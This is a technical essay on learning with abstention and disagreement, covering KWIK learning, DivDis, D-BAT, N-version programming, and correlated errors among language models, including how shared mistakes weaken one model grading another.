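1. An adversary picks a true function from a class H that the learner knows.
2. The adversary picks an input and shows it to the learner.
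3. The learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know".
4. If a prediction is off by more than a tolerance ε, the learner loses the game.
5. If the learner says "I don't know", it observes the label, which may be noisy. Otherwise it observes nothing.
6. The game returns to step 2 with a new input.

A good learner loses with probability at most δ and says "I don't know" only a limited number of times. For a finite class without noise, it can follow the unanimity rule and ask whenever the remaining functions disagree. Each answer it receives eliminates at least one function, so it asks at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), no learner that must never be wrong can abstain less often than one that follows this rule.

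Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present unless another, the peacemaker, is there. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict the outcome for every group.

Without realizability, the learner can be wrong even when all remaining hypotheses agree, as the bar example shows. Suppose the patrons are Ann, Bob and Cy, and a fight breaks out only when Ann and Bob are both there, a rule outside the hypothesis class. On the first night Ann comes alone. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner asks for the outcome, and the absence of a fight rules out Ann as the instigator. A night with Bob alone rules out Bob. Both remaining hypotheses make Cy the instigator, so the learner wrongly predicts no fight when Ann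 and Bob come together.

The learner gets no label for that evening because it did not ask for one. Li and colleagues note that if no hypothesis is left, the true function must lie outside the class. But with two possible outputs and no noise, this method can never eliminate every hypothesis. The learner asks only when some hypotheses predict a fight and others don't, so at least one survives whatever the answer. The learner can run out of hypotheses only when there are three or more possible outputs.

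Li and colleagues' bound on the number of questions should hold even if the true function is outside H, but they acknowledge that the predictions then "need not be accurate". They list this unrealizable case as an open problem.

### Taylor's criticism and the grain of truth

In a 2016 talk that MIRI later published, Jessica Taylor raised the objection that realizability is unrealistic because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. Even if the class only needs to contain the labelling rule and not a model of the universe, the true function in Taylor's version of the game gives the probability that a person will label an image as a cat. The class must therefore contain an accurate model of human judgement on every image that might come up, including strange ones. A class of linear heads is unlikely to contain such a model.

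Enlarging the class is a difficult solution because the number of questions a KWIK learner may have to ask can grow quickly. For rules of the form "all of these switches are on", chosen from n switches, Li and colleagues show that a learner that is allowed to make mistakes makes at most n + 1, while a KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 switches, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may have to ask roughly a million questions.

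Taylor's weaker condition, the grain of truth, requires the learner's prior Q to give every rule at least 1/k of the probability that the correct prior P gives it. Equivalently, Q is a mixture in which P has a weight of at least 1/k, which is close to how Taylor and colleagues describe the condition.

The condition has a useful consequence. Let D be any sequence of labels. Adding up Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k over all the rules f that produce D gives Q(D) ≥ P(D)/k, and taking logarithms gives

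−log₂ Q(D) ≤ −log₂ P(D) + log₂ k.

The left side is the learner's total surprise at the labels, in bits. With k = 1,000, this total exceeds that of a learner with the correct prior by at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence. A learner with a slightly wrong prior therefore cannot keep making confident mistakes indefinitely if it sees the labels.

The learner also loses ten bits if it makes one prediction with 99.9% confidence and is wrong, so it may use up its whole allowance on a single important case. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a post on alignment and learning theory, raises the same difficulty about online learning, in which a learner sees the true answer after each prediction. Bounds limit the total number of errors but not when they occur, so one might fall on a pivotal decision.

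The grain of truth condition solves only part of the problem with relying on agreement. Suppose the intended concept has a probability of 0.0005 under Q, a rival has 0.5, and both fit the source data. The odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in the rival's favour however many source examples arrive. A learner that requires every rule with a positive probability to agree would still ask about a cow on sand, but with a rich set of rules it would ask about almost everything. A learner that ignores very unlikely rules would answer incorrectly. If the encoder has lost the information about the animal, as in Example B, the intended concept has a probability of zero and the condition fails. MIRI said only that initial results for the idea suggested a learner could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, such as online supervised learning.

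### Unanimity when the family is wrong

Other researchers have kept the unanimity rule but weakened its guarantee. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, do not require the class to contain a perfect classifier. Their strategy finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, adds every other classifier whose training error is within a certain margin of that classifier's, and answers only when they all agree. The margin shrinks as the training set grows.

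With high probability, every classifier's training error is within half the margin of its true error. The best classifier in the class then has a training error within the margin of the lowest one, so it belongs to the collection, and any unanimous answer is also its answer. The system is therefore guaranteed to do as well as the best classifier in the class on every input it answers, though that classifier may be wrong on some of them. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the result in the same terms.

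The staircase light from Example A shows how much this depends on the data. If all four switch positions occur equally often with correct labels, four linear rules tie for best. Each is wrong about a different position, so they never all agree, and the strategy refuses every input. If both switches are up in only 1% of the records and the other positions are equally common, "at least one switch is up" is wrong 1% of the time, while every other linear rule is wrong at least 33% of the time. With enough data, only that rule remains, and the strategy answers every input, including the one it gets wrong. If the records never show both switches up, as in the original example, the guarantee does not apply to that position, because it assumes training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

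Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relax KWIK by letting the best function in the class differ somewhat from the truth, in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. They find that this can make learning substantially slower, even in simple problems. The relaxation also helps only if the class contains a good approximation, but every linear classifier gets XOR wrong in at least one of the four switch positions.

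Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study a setting closer to the one in which people use heads, where the family may not contain a correct classifier and the learner sees a label only when it abstains. They look for strategies that make few mistakes without abstaining much more often than the best error-free classifier in a given family, which may also abstain. This standard is stricter than Wiener and El-Yaniv's in one respect, since it counts errors against the true labels rather than the best available rule. But a learner can discover a confident mistake only if it sometimes abstains on inputs it could have answered, so that it sees their labels.

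Khani and colleagues' method for choosing which examples to label skips any question the system can already answer by adding and subtracting earlier examples. It needs half as many labels as random selection to answer the same share of questions. The skipped labels would add nothing if the true mapping is in the model family, but if it isn't, they are the ones that could have shown that a unanimous answer was wrong.

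## DivDis: several linear heads on one shared network

Lee and colleagues proposed DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", in 2022 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. The method trains a few heads, usually two, on top of a deep network and pushes them towards different parts of the consistent set. This makes it usable on photographs and text, but it lacks the guarantee that Khani and colleagues' parser has.

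### The training objective

At each training step, DivDis takes a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs, and adjusts the network to reduce

source loss + λ1 × mutual information + λ2 × label-proportion term,

where λ1 and λ2 are weights that the user sets. The source loss penalizes each head for giving a low probability to the correct source label.

The mutual information term is the diversity objective. For each pair of heads, it measures how much one head's answer on a target input reveals about the other's:

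I = Σ p(y1, y2) · log [ p(y1, y2) / (p(y1) · p(y2)) ].

Here p(y1, y2) is the share of target inputs on which the first head predicts y1 and the second predicts y2, and the sum runs over all pairs of predictions. The term is 0 when the two heads' predictions are independent. Lee and colleagues chose it over a direct reward for disagreement because a head and its opposite disagree on every input even though they use the same features.

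Example B shows the difference with 1,000 target images, 250 for each combination of animal and background. The first head in this table classifies by background.

| Rule of the second head | Images on which the heads disagree | Mutual information | Fits the source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Background, with the answers reversed | 1,000 | 1 bit | No |
| Animal | 500 | 0 bits | Yes |
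| Always "cow" | 500 | 0 bits | No |

Only the animal head does well on both counts. A head that always predicts "cow" also has no mutual information with the first head. The source labels rule it out here, but a network that can distinguish source images from target images might fit the source labels and still label every target image "cow". The optional label-proportion term discourages this by penalizing a head whose predictions on the target data depart from the proportions the user expects.

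The objective works best when the rival and intended concepts are independent on the target data. If only 100 of the 1,000 images had an unusual background, split evenly between cows and camels, a head that classified animals perfectly and one that classified backgrounds perfectly would still share 0.53 bits of mutual information. Training would keep pushing the heads to disagree on images where both concepts give the same answer. In their chest X-ray experiment, Lee and colleagues balanced the unlabelled images so that half of them had drains.

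### Training the encoder along with the heads

The heads share every layer except the last, so what they can express depends on whether the shared encoder changes during training. Lee and colleagues give a single training procedure, which updates all of the network's parameters with the full objective, and describe no experiment with a frozen encoder. The accompanying code repository, *DivDis* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), has one diversity loss for all the experiments. The exception is a small test on points in a plane, where 20 linear heads classify the points by their two coordinates.

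Training the encoder changes the diagnosis of Example B. If the encoder passes on only the background, both heads have to use it and their mutual information is high. Any change to the encoder that passes on information about the animal lets one head reduce the mutual information without making errors on the source data. The diversity objective can therefore improve the features as well as the heads. The relevant class of functions is then everything the whole network can compute from the pixels, which is very large for a deep network.

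With DivDis as published, an inexpressible concept is likely only if the input lacks the information or the network is too small. Freezing a pretrained encoder to save computation brings the problem back. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2022) trains many diverse classifiers on features from a pretrained image network, and calls the point dividing encoder from classifier "somewhat arbitrary". The classifiers have two hidden layers each because they need enough width and depth to compute different functions of the features.

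### Two tests with a complete spurious correlation

Each image in the first test joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR. In the source data, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck. The target data combine digits and vehicles at random, and the intended concept is the vehicle. An ordinary network learns the digit, which is much easier, and gets 50% of the target labels right, no better than chance. DivDis trains two heads, uses a single target label to choose between them, and gets over 75% right.

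The second test uses Waterbirds, a set of images in which birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed those 240, so the background matched the type of bird in every remaining training image, and left the target data unchanged. They gave DivDis 16 target labels for choosing a head.

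| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.0% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 34.8% |
| The same ensemble, with target labels used to choose one member | 36.0% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error | 47.1% |
| DivDis without the label-proportion term | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

DivDis has an advantage over most of these methods because it uses unlabelled target images and a few target labels. The labels explain little of the gap, since choosing the best member of an ordinary ensemble raised the ensemble's score by only 1.2 points. Most of the gain must come from training the heads to differ on target images. The ensemble's score also shows that a search without a diversity objective can be misleading, because most of its networks did not learn to recognize the birds even though they could have.

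Other results were weaker. On the original version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the correlation is strong but incomplete, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, while an earlier method called JTT reached 81.1% when tuned for that measure. On collages of several small images, four heads reached only 53.4% on the CIFAR part. On the chest X-rays, which contain a natural correlation, the area under the curve (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain. The large improvements were on data that researchers built to have two clean, competing features.

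### If the intended concept is not expressible

Example B with a frozen encoder shows what the DivDis objective does when no head can compute the intended concept. We can compare two outcomes for a pair of heads that can use only the background.

- Both heads classify by background with full confidence. The source loss is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 in the natural units that the code uses.
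- One head classifies by background and the other gives every image a 50% chance of being a cow. The mutual information is 0, but the second head's source loss is 0.69.

If the effective weight on mutual information is above 1, the total loss is lower when one head is ruined than when both agree. Lee and colleagues set λ1 to 10 in most experiments. Their printed code averages over a two-by-two grid in which only one entry is a real pair, so the effective weight is 2.5, which is still above 1.

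Anyone who checks the heads separately can detect this, since one of them would get about half of the source labels wrong. But a user would probably blame a badly tuned λ1 and lower it. Lee and colleagues found that source accuracy tracked worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and suggest that users can tune both weights on held-out source data alone. In Example B, that advice leads to a weight below 1, where agreement has the lower loss of the two outcomes, so the heads reach the false agreement described earlier.

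Heads may also disagree without any of them being right. In Lee and colleagues' test on points in a plane, the source data fill the upper left quarter of a square, labeled 0, and the lower right quarter, labeled 1. The target data fill the whole square. The 20 linear heads spread out until they covered the range of lines that fit the source data, which Lee and colleagues call a "dense covering" on their project page. One of those lines was the intended boundary, the vertical axis.

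The intended rule could instead give the label 1 only to the lower right quarter. Every line that fits the source data passes through the centre of the square and gives opposite labels to points directly opposite each other across the centre. Each head is therefore wrong on exactly half of the other two quarters. The heads disagree widely and a person answers the resulting questions, but DivDis selects a head that is wrong on a quarter of the square, because the selection step always returns the most accurate head, even if that head is inaccurate.

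### Counting features

In small examples, whether heads agree can depend on the number of inputs and features. A linear head on d features has d + 1 parameters, one weight per feature and a constant b. To produce any desired labelling, we can require a score of 1 on the inputs with one label and −1 on the rest, which gives one linear equation per input. If there are at most d + 1 source and target inputs in total and they lie in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), these equations always have a solution. A linear head can then fit every source label and give any combination of answers on the target inputs.

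Example A has two features, so each head has three adjustable numbers. There are four switch positions, and the three source labels determined every head's answer for the fourth. Adding the product uv as a feature gave each head a fourth adjustable number, so the heads could disagree on that answer.

Modern encoders produce far more features. Lee and colleagues built on the code for *group DRO*, whose sample command for CelebA trains ResNet-50, an image network that passes 2,048 features to its last layer. A linear head on those features can fit any labelling of up to 2,049 inputs in general position. With 1,000 source images and 1,000 target images, one head could match every source label and label the target images at random. The heads would not have to agree on any target image, whatever the intended concept was. Disagreement would also mean little, since two heads could differ on a target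 image without representing any concept that a person would recognize.

Larger datasets exceed this limit. The altered Waterbirds training set has 4,555 images, so counting alone does not settle what linear heads on a frozen ResNet-50 could do with it. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) quotes a standard result on how many labels are enough to bring every consistent linear classifier within an error rate ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number grows as

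(d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 2,048 features, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, this comes to about 940,000 labelled examples, ignoring a constant factor. The result also assumes realizability and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A complete spurious correlation that breaks on the target data violates the second assumption.

Even when the features are in general position, ordinary training may not find a linear head that separates them. Two images with different intended answers may differ by only 0.001 in a single feature. To separate their scores by 2, a linear head would need a weight of 2,000 on that feature, which ordinary training is unlikely to reach. An encoder that retains very little information about the animal can therefore behave much like the one in Example B.

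### Agreement caused by the training process

A large network has thousands of features, so its heads are rarely forced to agree. When they do agree, the cause is often more ordinary, such as a weak diversity term or training that stopped too early. In Lee and colleagues' learning curves for two heads on the points in a plane, both heads fitted the source data with nearly the same boundary for roughly the first 100 steps, then separated. Anyone who stopped at step 100 would have seen the heads agree, even though the task had two very different solutions and the heads could express both.

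The loss function may also be at fault. Disagreement is hard to maximize directly, so networks are trained on surrogate losses instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that several common surrogates are inconsistent, meaning that even perfectly minimizing the loss need not maximize disagreement. The training algorithm can also favor a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for the standard algorithm on a version of the XOR task.

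These findings cast doubt on the earlier illustrative assumption that training misses an available disagreement only 5% of the time. If it misses one 60% of the time, the probabilities after the heads agree become about 0.57 that no rival differs, 0.22 that training missed the disagreement, and 0.22 that the intended concept is inexpressible. Retraining with a larger λ1, for longer and from several starting points is then worthwhile, because a missed disagreement is likely enough to check for.

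### An error that all heads share never prompts a question

DivDis collects labels for the examples on which its heads differ most, then keeps the head that got the most of them right. This method needs very few labels if one head is right. In the digit-and-vehicle test, one label was enough, compared with about 32 when images were chosen at random.

With two heads and two categories, however, one head must be right whenever the two disagree, so a user who saw only these labels would never see an image that both heads get wrong.

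Such images are probably common in the digit-and-vehicle test, even though DivDis did well there. Suppose one head classifies the digit perfectly, while the other classifies the vehicle correctly 75% of the time and its errors don't depend on the digit. The heads agree on half of the target images. On a quarter of those, the vehicle head has made an error that happens to match the digit, so the shared answer is wrong. The vehicle head's error rate is also 25% overall. It is no more likely to be right when the digit head agrees with it, because the digit and the vehicle are independent in the target data.

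Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the number of random target labels needed to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 · (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, 95% confidence and a difference of 25 percentage points, m is about 140. The absolute error rates do not appear in the formula. Heads with error rates of 45% and 70% need exactly as many labels as heads with error rates of 0% and 25%, and the bound offers no warning that the first pair is useless.

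CAL, an active-learning algorithm from 1994, has the same blind spot as DivDis because it also requests labels only for points on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) warns that this kind of sampling is "highly sensitive to the design of the committee", the group of models whose predictions it compares.

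### Later methods with several heads

*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) extends the approach to finding outliers, unlabelled images that belong to none of the known categories. It trains heads with the same mutual information term and gives each image a score that rises as the heads' predictions become more similar. It treats a high score as a sign that the image belongs to a known category. The method therefore keeps the same weakness, because an outlier that every head mistakes for the same known category would receive a high score.

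*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) puts many heads on one network, then uses a few labelled target examples to give more weight to the heads that fit them best. This takes less computation than retraining and is more flexible than choosing a single head, but if all the heads give the same wrong answer to an input, any weighted average of them does too. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear last layer with a set of diverse classifiers that compare inputs with learned prototypes. This method often beat the previous best worst-group accuracy across nine datasets. Daniels and colleagues apply selective disagreement to tampered measurements and compare their results with DivDis. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that DivDis is highly sensitive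 to the choice of encoder.

### Random checks of agreed inputs

The simplest remedy is to label some of the inputs on which the heads agree, chosen at random. If the heads' shared answers are wrong at a rate p, the chance that n random checks turn up no error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate after n checks without an error:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

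| Checks without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixteen labels, the usual DivDis budget, support only a weak claim about how often the heads are wrong on inputs where they agree. Finding no errors in 300 labels on such inputs would bound the error rate at about 1%, and finding one would raise the bound to about 1.6%. High error rates take far fewer checks to detect. In the digit-and-vehicle calculation, where a quarter of the shared answers are wrong, ten checks would find at least one error 94% of the time.

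The bound's main advantage is that it makes no assumptions about the encoder, the head class or the diversity objective. It assumes that the person labels correctly and that the checked inputs are a random sample of those on which the heads agree when the system is in use. If the distribution of inputs later changes, the bound no longer applies.

It is also an average, so it can hide a small group of inputs on which the heads always fail. If cows on sand made up 0.5% of the agreed images and the heads misclassified all of them, 300 random checks would include none of them 22% of the time. Someone who suspects a particular group can check 300 images from that group alone, but this requires guessing the rival concept, and DivDis was meant to make that guess unnecessary.

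Lee and colleagues also describe a way to inspect the heads without target labels. They applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, to source images from the digit-and-vehicle test. Both heads gave the same answer, but Grad-CAM showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person could choose the right head from one training image. Grad-CAM could also reveal when heads agree but have all learned the wrong concept, for instance if both heads in the cow example relied on the grass. It is less helpful when the rival and intended concepts occupy the same part of the image, as a cow's colour and shape do.

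## Separately trained networks that make the same mistakes

DivDis's heads share every layer except the last, so if the encoder discards a feature, no head can use it. Giving each classifier its own network removes the shared encoder, but separately trained networks can still have much in common and often make the same mistakes.

### D-BAT: training a second network to contradict the first

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) propose D-BAT ("diversity by disagreement training"), a method that uses separate networks. They object to Teney's reliance on a fixed pretrained encoder because the encoder may already have dropped a feature the classifiers need, as in Example B.

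D-BAT trains its networks one after another. The first learns the source data in the ordinary way. The second then minimizes

source loss + α × agreement with the first network on target data,

where α is a weight that the user sets. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but found it unstable. With two categories, the agreement term for a target input is

−log [ p1 · (1 − p2) + (1 − p1) · p2 ],

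where p1 and p2 are the probabilities that the two networks give to "cow". The bracket is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network is 99% confident that an image shows a cow. The second network's penalty is 3.9 if it is also 99% confident in "cow", 0.69 if it is undecided, and 0.02 if it is 99% confident in "camel".

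DivDis's penalty is lowest when two heads' predictions are independent, but D-BAT's is lowest when the second network disagrees with the first on every target image. On the 1,000 target images of Example B, a perfect animal classifier disagrees with a background classifier on only 500. A network that can tell source images from target images could get a lower penalty by classifying the background correctly on source images and reversing its answers on target images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

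D-BAT's clearest success is on coloured handwritten digits. In the source data each digit always has the same colour, so colour and shape predict the label equally well. In the test data the colours are random, so only shape predicts the label. An ordinary network gets 12.3% of the test images right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT networks, chosen by accuracy on validation data, gets 90.2%. The ordinary network therefore failed because training led it to rely on colour, not because a network couldn't learn the shapes.

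The results also depend on the choice of unlabelled data. On images that join a digit to a car or a truck, much like those in the DivDis test, D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy when its unlabelled images came from the test distribution. It reached only 58.0%, compared with 50% for chance, when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. The result can also depend on the networks' architecture.

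Pagliardini and colleagues justify the method with an inequality. They assume that at least one function in the class is optimal on both source and target data, which in the terms used here means that the intended concept is expressible. Then

error of the first network on target data ≤ the most that any function in the consistent set disagrees with it there.

This extends the argument for unanimity to partial disagreement. The intended concept is in the consistent set, so the first network disagrees with it no more than with the member of that set it disagrees with most. Guaranteed error bounds based on disagreement rest on the same reasoning. The reasoning assumes that the class contains the intended concept, so it fails in Example B, where the class does not. Giving each classifier its own network makes this assumption more plausible, but D-BAT does not check it.

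### What separate networks still have in common

Two networks that learn from raw images can each retain information about both the animal and the background. Separate training doesn't remove every cause of false agreement, though. If the intended concept is a colour and all the photographs are black and white, the input lacks the relevant information, and adding more networks won't help.

A shared architecture can have the same effect. In Example A, two linear classifiers trained independently would both compute "at least one switch is up". Shared pretraining can also undo the separation. If two teams freeze the same pretrained encoder and train their own heads on it, both networks use the same features.

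Separate networks also tend to prefer the same simple rules, as the ordinary ensemble did in Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds test. D-BAT counters this preference directly, but Pagliardini and colleagues describe it as looking for a good rule among the few simplest ones. If the intended concept is the tenth simplest rule that fits the labels, two networks trained with D-BAT will probably learn two other rules.

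Software engineers faced a similar problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently and the versions vote on each output. The method assumes that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which students at two universities wrote from one specification. They ran a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independent failures would have predicted, and on two inputs eight versions failed. Some of the faults came from the same gap in understanding.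 For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180. The experiment is evidence of shared errors in general, not of an error that every version makes, since other students wrote correct versions in the same language. Knight and Leveson note that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, though they thought such a fault very unlikely. Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

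### Disagreement as an estimate of error

For a time, disagreement between separate networks seemed to be a way to measure their error without labels. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained pairs of networks on separate datasets and found that the networks in a pair disagreed roughly as often as each was wrong. However, the two rates don't have to match. If both networks have an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same input.

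In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the match nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and varied what differed between the two training runs. The figures below are for 10,000 training images.

| What differs between the runs | Test error | Disagreement | Gap (points) |
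|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 |

Disagreement matches error less closely in the last two rows, where the networks shared their training images. There it understates the error, so a user relying on it would think the networks better than they are. Across all the paper's settings, the error of pairs trained on the same images was typically up to 1.3 times the disagreement.

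The equality also implies that the networks share many errors. With two categories, two networks that each have error rate ε and are both wrong on a share s of inputs disagree on a share 2(ε − s). Setting this equal to ε gives s = ε/2, so each network shares half of its errors with the other. At an error rate of 10%, both would be wrong on 5% of inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. When they agreed, they would be wrong 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% under independence. Agreement would still be useful evidence, since a single network is wrong 10% of the time, but it would be much weaker evidence than if the errors were independent.

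These findings concern shared errors in general. Jiang and colleagues did not examine whether their networks could have represented the right answers, and most of the tests used new images from the same source as the training images.

Jiang and colleagues did test some changes of domain with PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven categories in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. The match was often closer for pretrained pairs than for pairs trained from scratch. This surprised the researchers, who had expected common pretraining to make the networks disagree too rarely, and it is some evidence that common pretraining does less damage than one might fear.

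### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Many training runs of a network are calibrated as a group if 70% of the images that 70% of the runs label "cow" do show cows, and the same holds for every other percentage and category.

With two categories, the proof takes a few lines. Consider only the images for which a share q of the runs answer "cow".

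- Two runs picked at random disagree if one says "cow" and the other "camel". The chance of this is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a share q of the images show cows, and a random run is wrong about each of these with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q show camels, and a random run is wrong about each of these with probability q. The error rate is again 2q(1 − q).

At q = 0.8, disagreement and error are both 32%. Since they are equal at every value of q, they are also equal overall. The proof places no restrictions on the networks or the training data, but it requires calibration on the data where the networks are used, which may differ from the training data.

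But calibration is a very strong condition when all the runs agree. At q = 1, every run answers "cow", and calibration requires every one of those images to show a cow. The condition therefore assumes that unanimous answers are correct, which is what is in doubt when the agreement may be false. The unanimous heads of Example B are badly calibrated, so they don't contradict the theorem, but the theorem doesn't help anyone who doesn't know that the heads are badly calibrated.

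Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of calibration error, which requires labels to compute. On CIFAR-10, that measure was three to four times the actual gap. In Example B, the measure is 1 and the gap is 0.5.

### The objection that the method is circular

Kirsch and Gal's main objection, in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), is that checking whether disagreement can be trusted on new data requires the labels it was supposed to replace. The check involves measuring calibration on that data, and someone who has the labels to do this "might just as well use the labels directly" to measure the error. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the note.

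Checking calibration on the source data is not enough, because calibration can be worse on new data. Using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kirsch and Gal measured calibration on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken pictures of the same categories from another collection. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets, it also worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and they saw the same on ImageNet and PACS.

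They do concede part of the original finding. The calibration measure grew with disagreement, but the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. This seems to be a real regularity that the calibration theorem doesn't explain. A user might reasonably rely on it for new photographs of familiar kinds, though it is an observed pattern and not a guarantee.

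Kirsch and Gal's experiment is mildly reassuring about agreement, because calibration was best on the images where the networks disagreed least. But neither dataset was designed to break a complete spurious correlation. Like the original study, the reply concerns networks' errors in general, and it does not establish whether there was an intended concept that the networks could not learn.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

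N-version programming has attracted new interest because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. People also ask several language models the same question and trust the majority answer, or use one model to grade another. These methods all work best if different models make different mistakes.

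In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often separately trained language models make the same mistakes. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
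|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

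Even dissimilar models are likely to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may choose the same plausible mistake on an exam. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The cause makes little difference to someone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness, since the shared answer is wrong either way.

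How often an agreed answer is wrong depends both on the rates in the table and on how often both models err on the same question. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both err. If they err independently, both are wrong on 4% of the questions, and 3.6% of their agreed answers are wrong. If both are wrong on 12% of the questions, 9.1% of their agreed answers are wrong.

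Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes account of both. It compares the observed agreement with what one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. In the second example above, with four options per question, the models agree on 79.2% of questions and independent models would agree on 65.3%, so the similarity is 0.40. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, but this version uses only their chosen answers.

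Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, the same trend that Kim and colleagues found. The figures can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' percentages because Goel and colleagues don't report how often two models agree when both are wrong. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different type of architecture might not be enough to restore diversity.

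Both studies found that shared mistakes can distort the results when one model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

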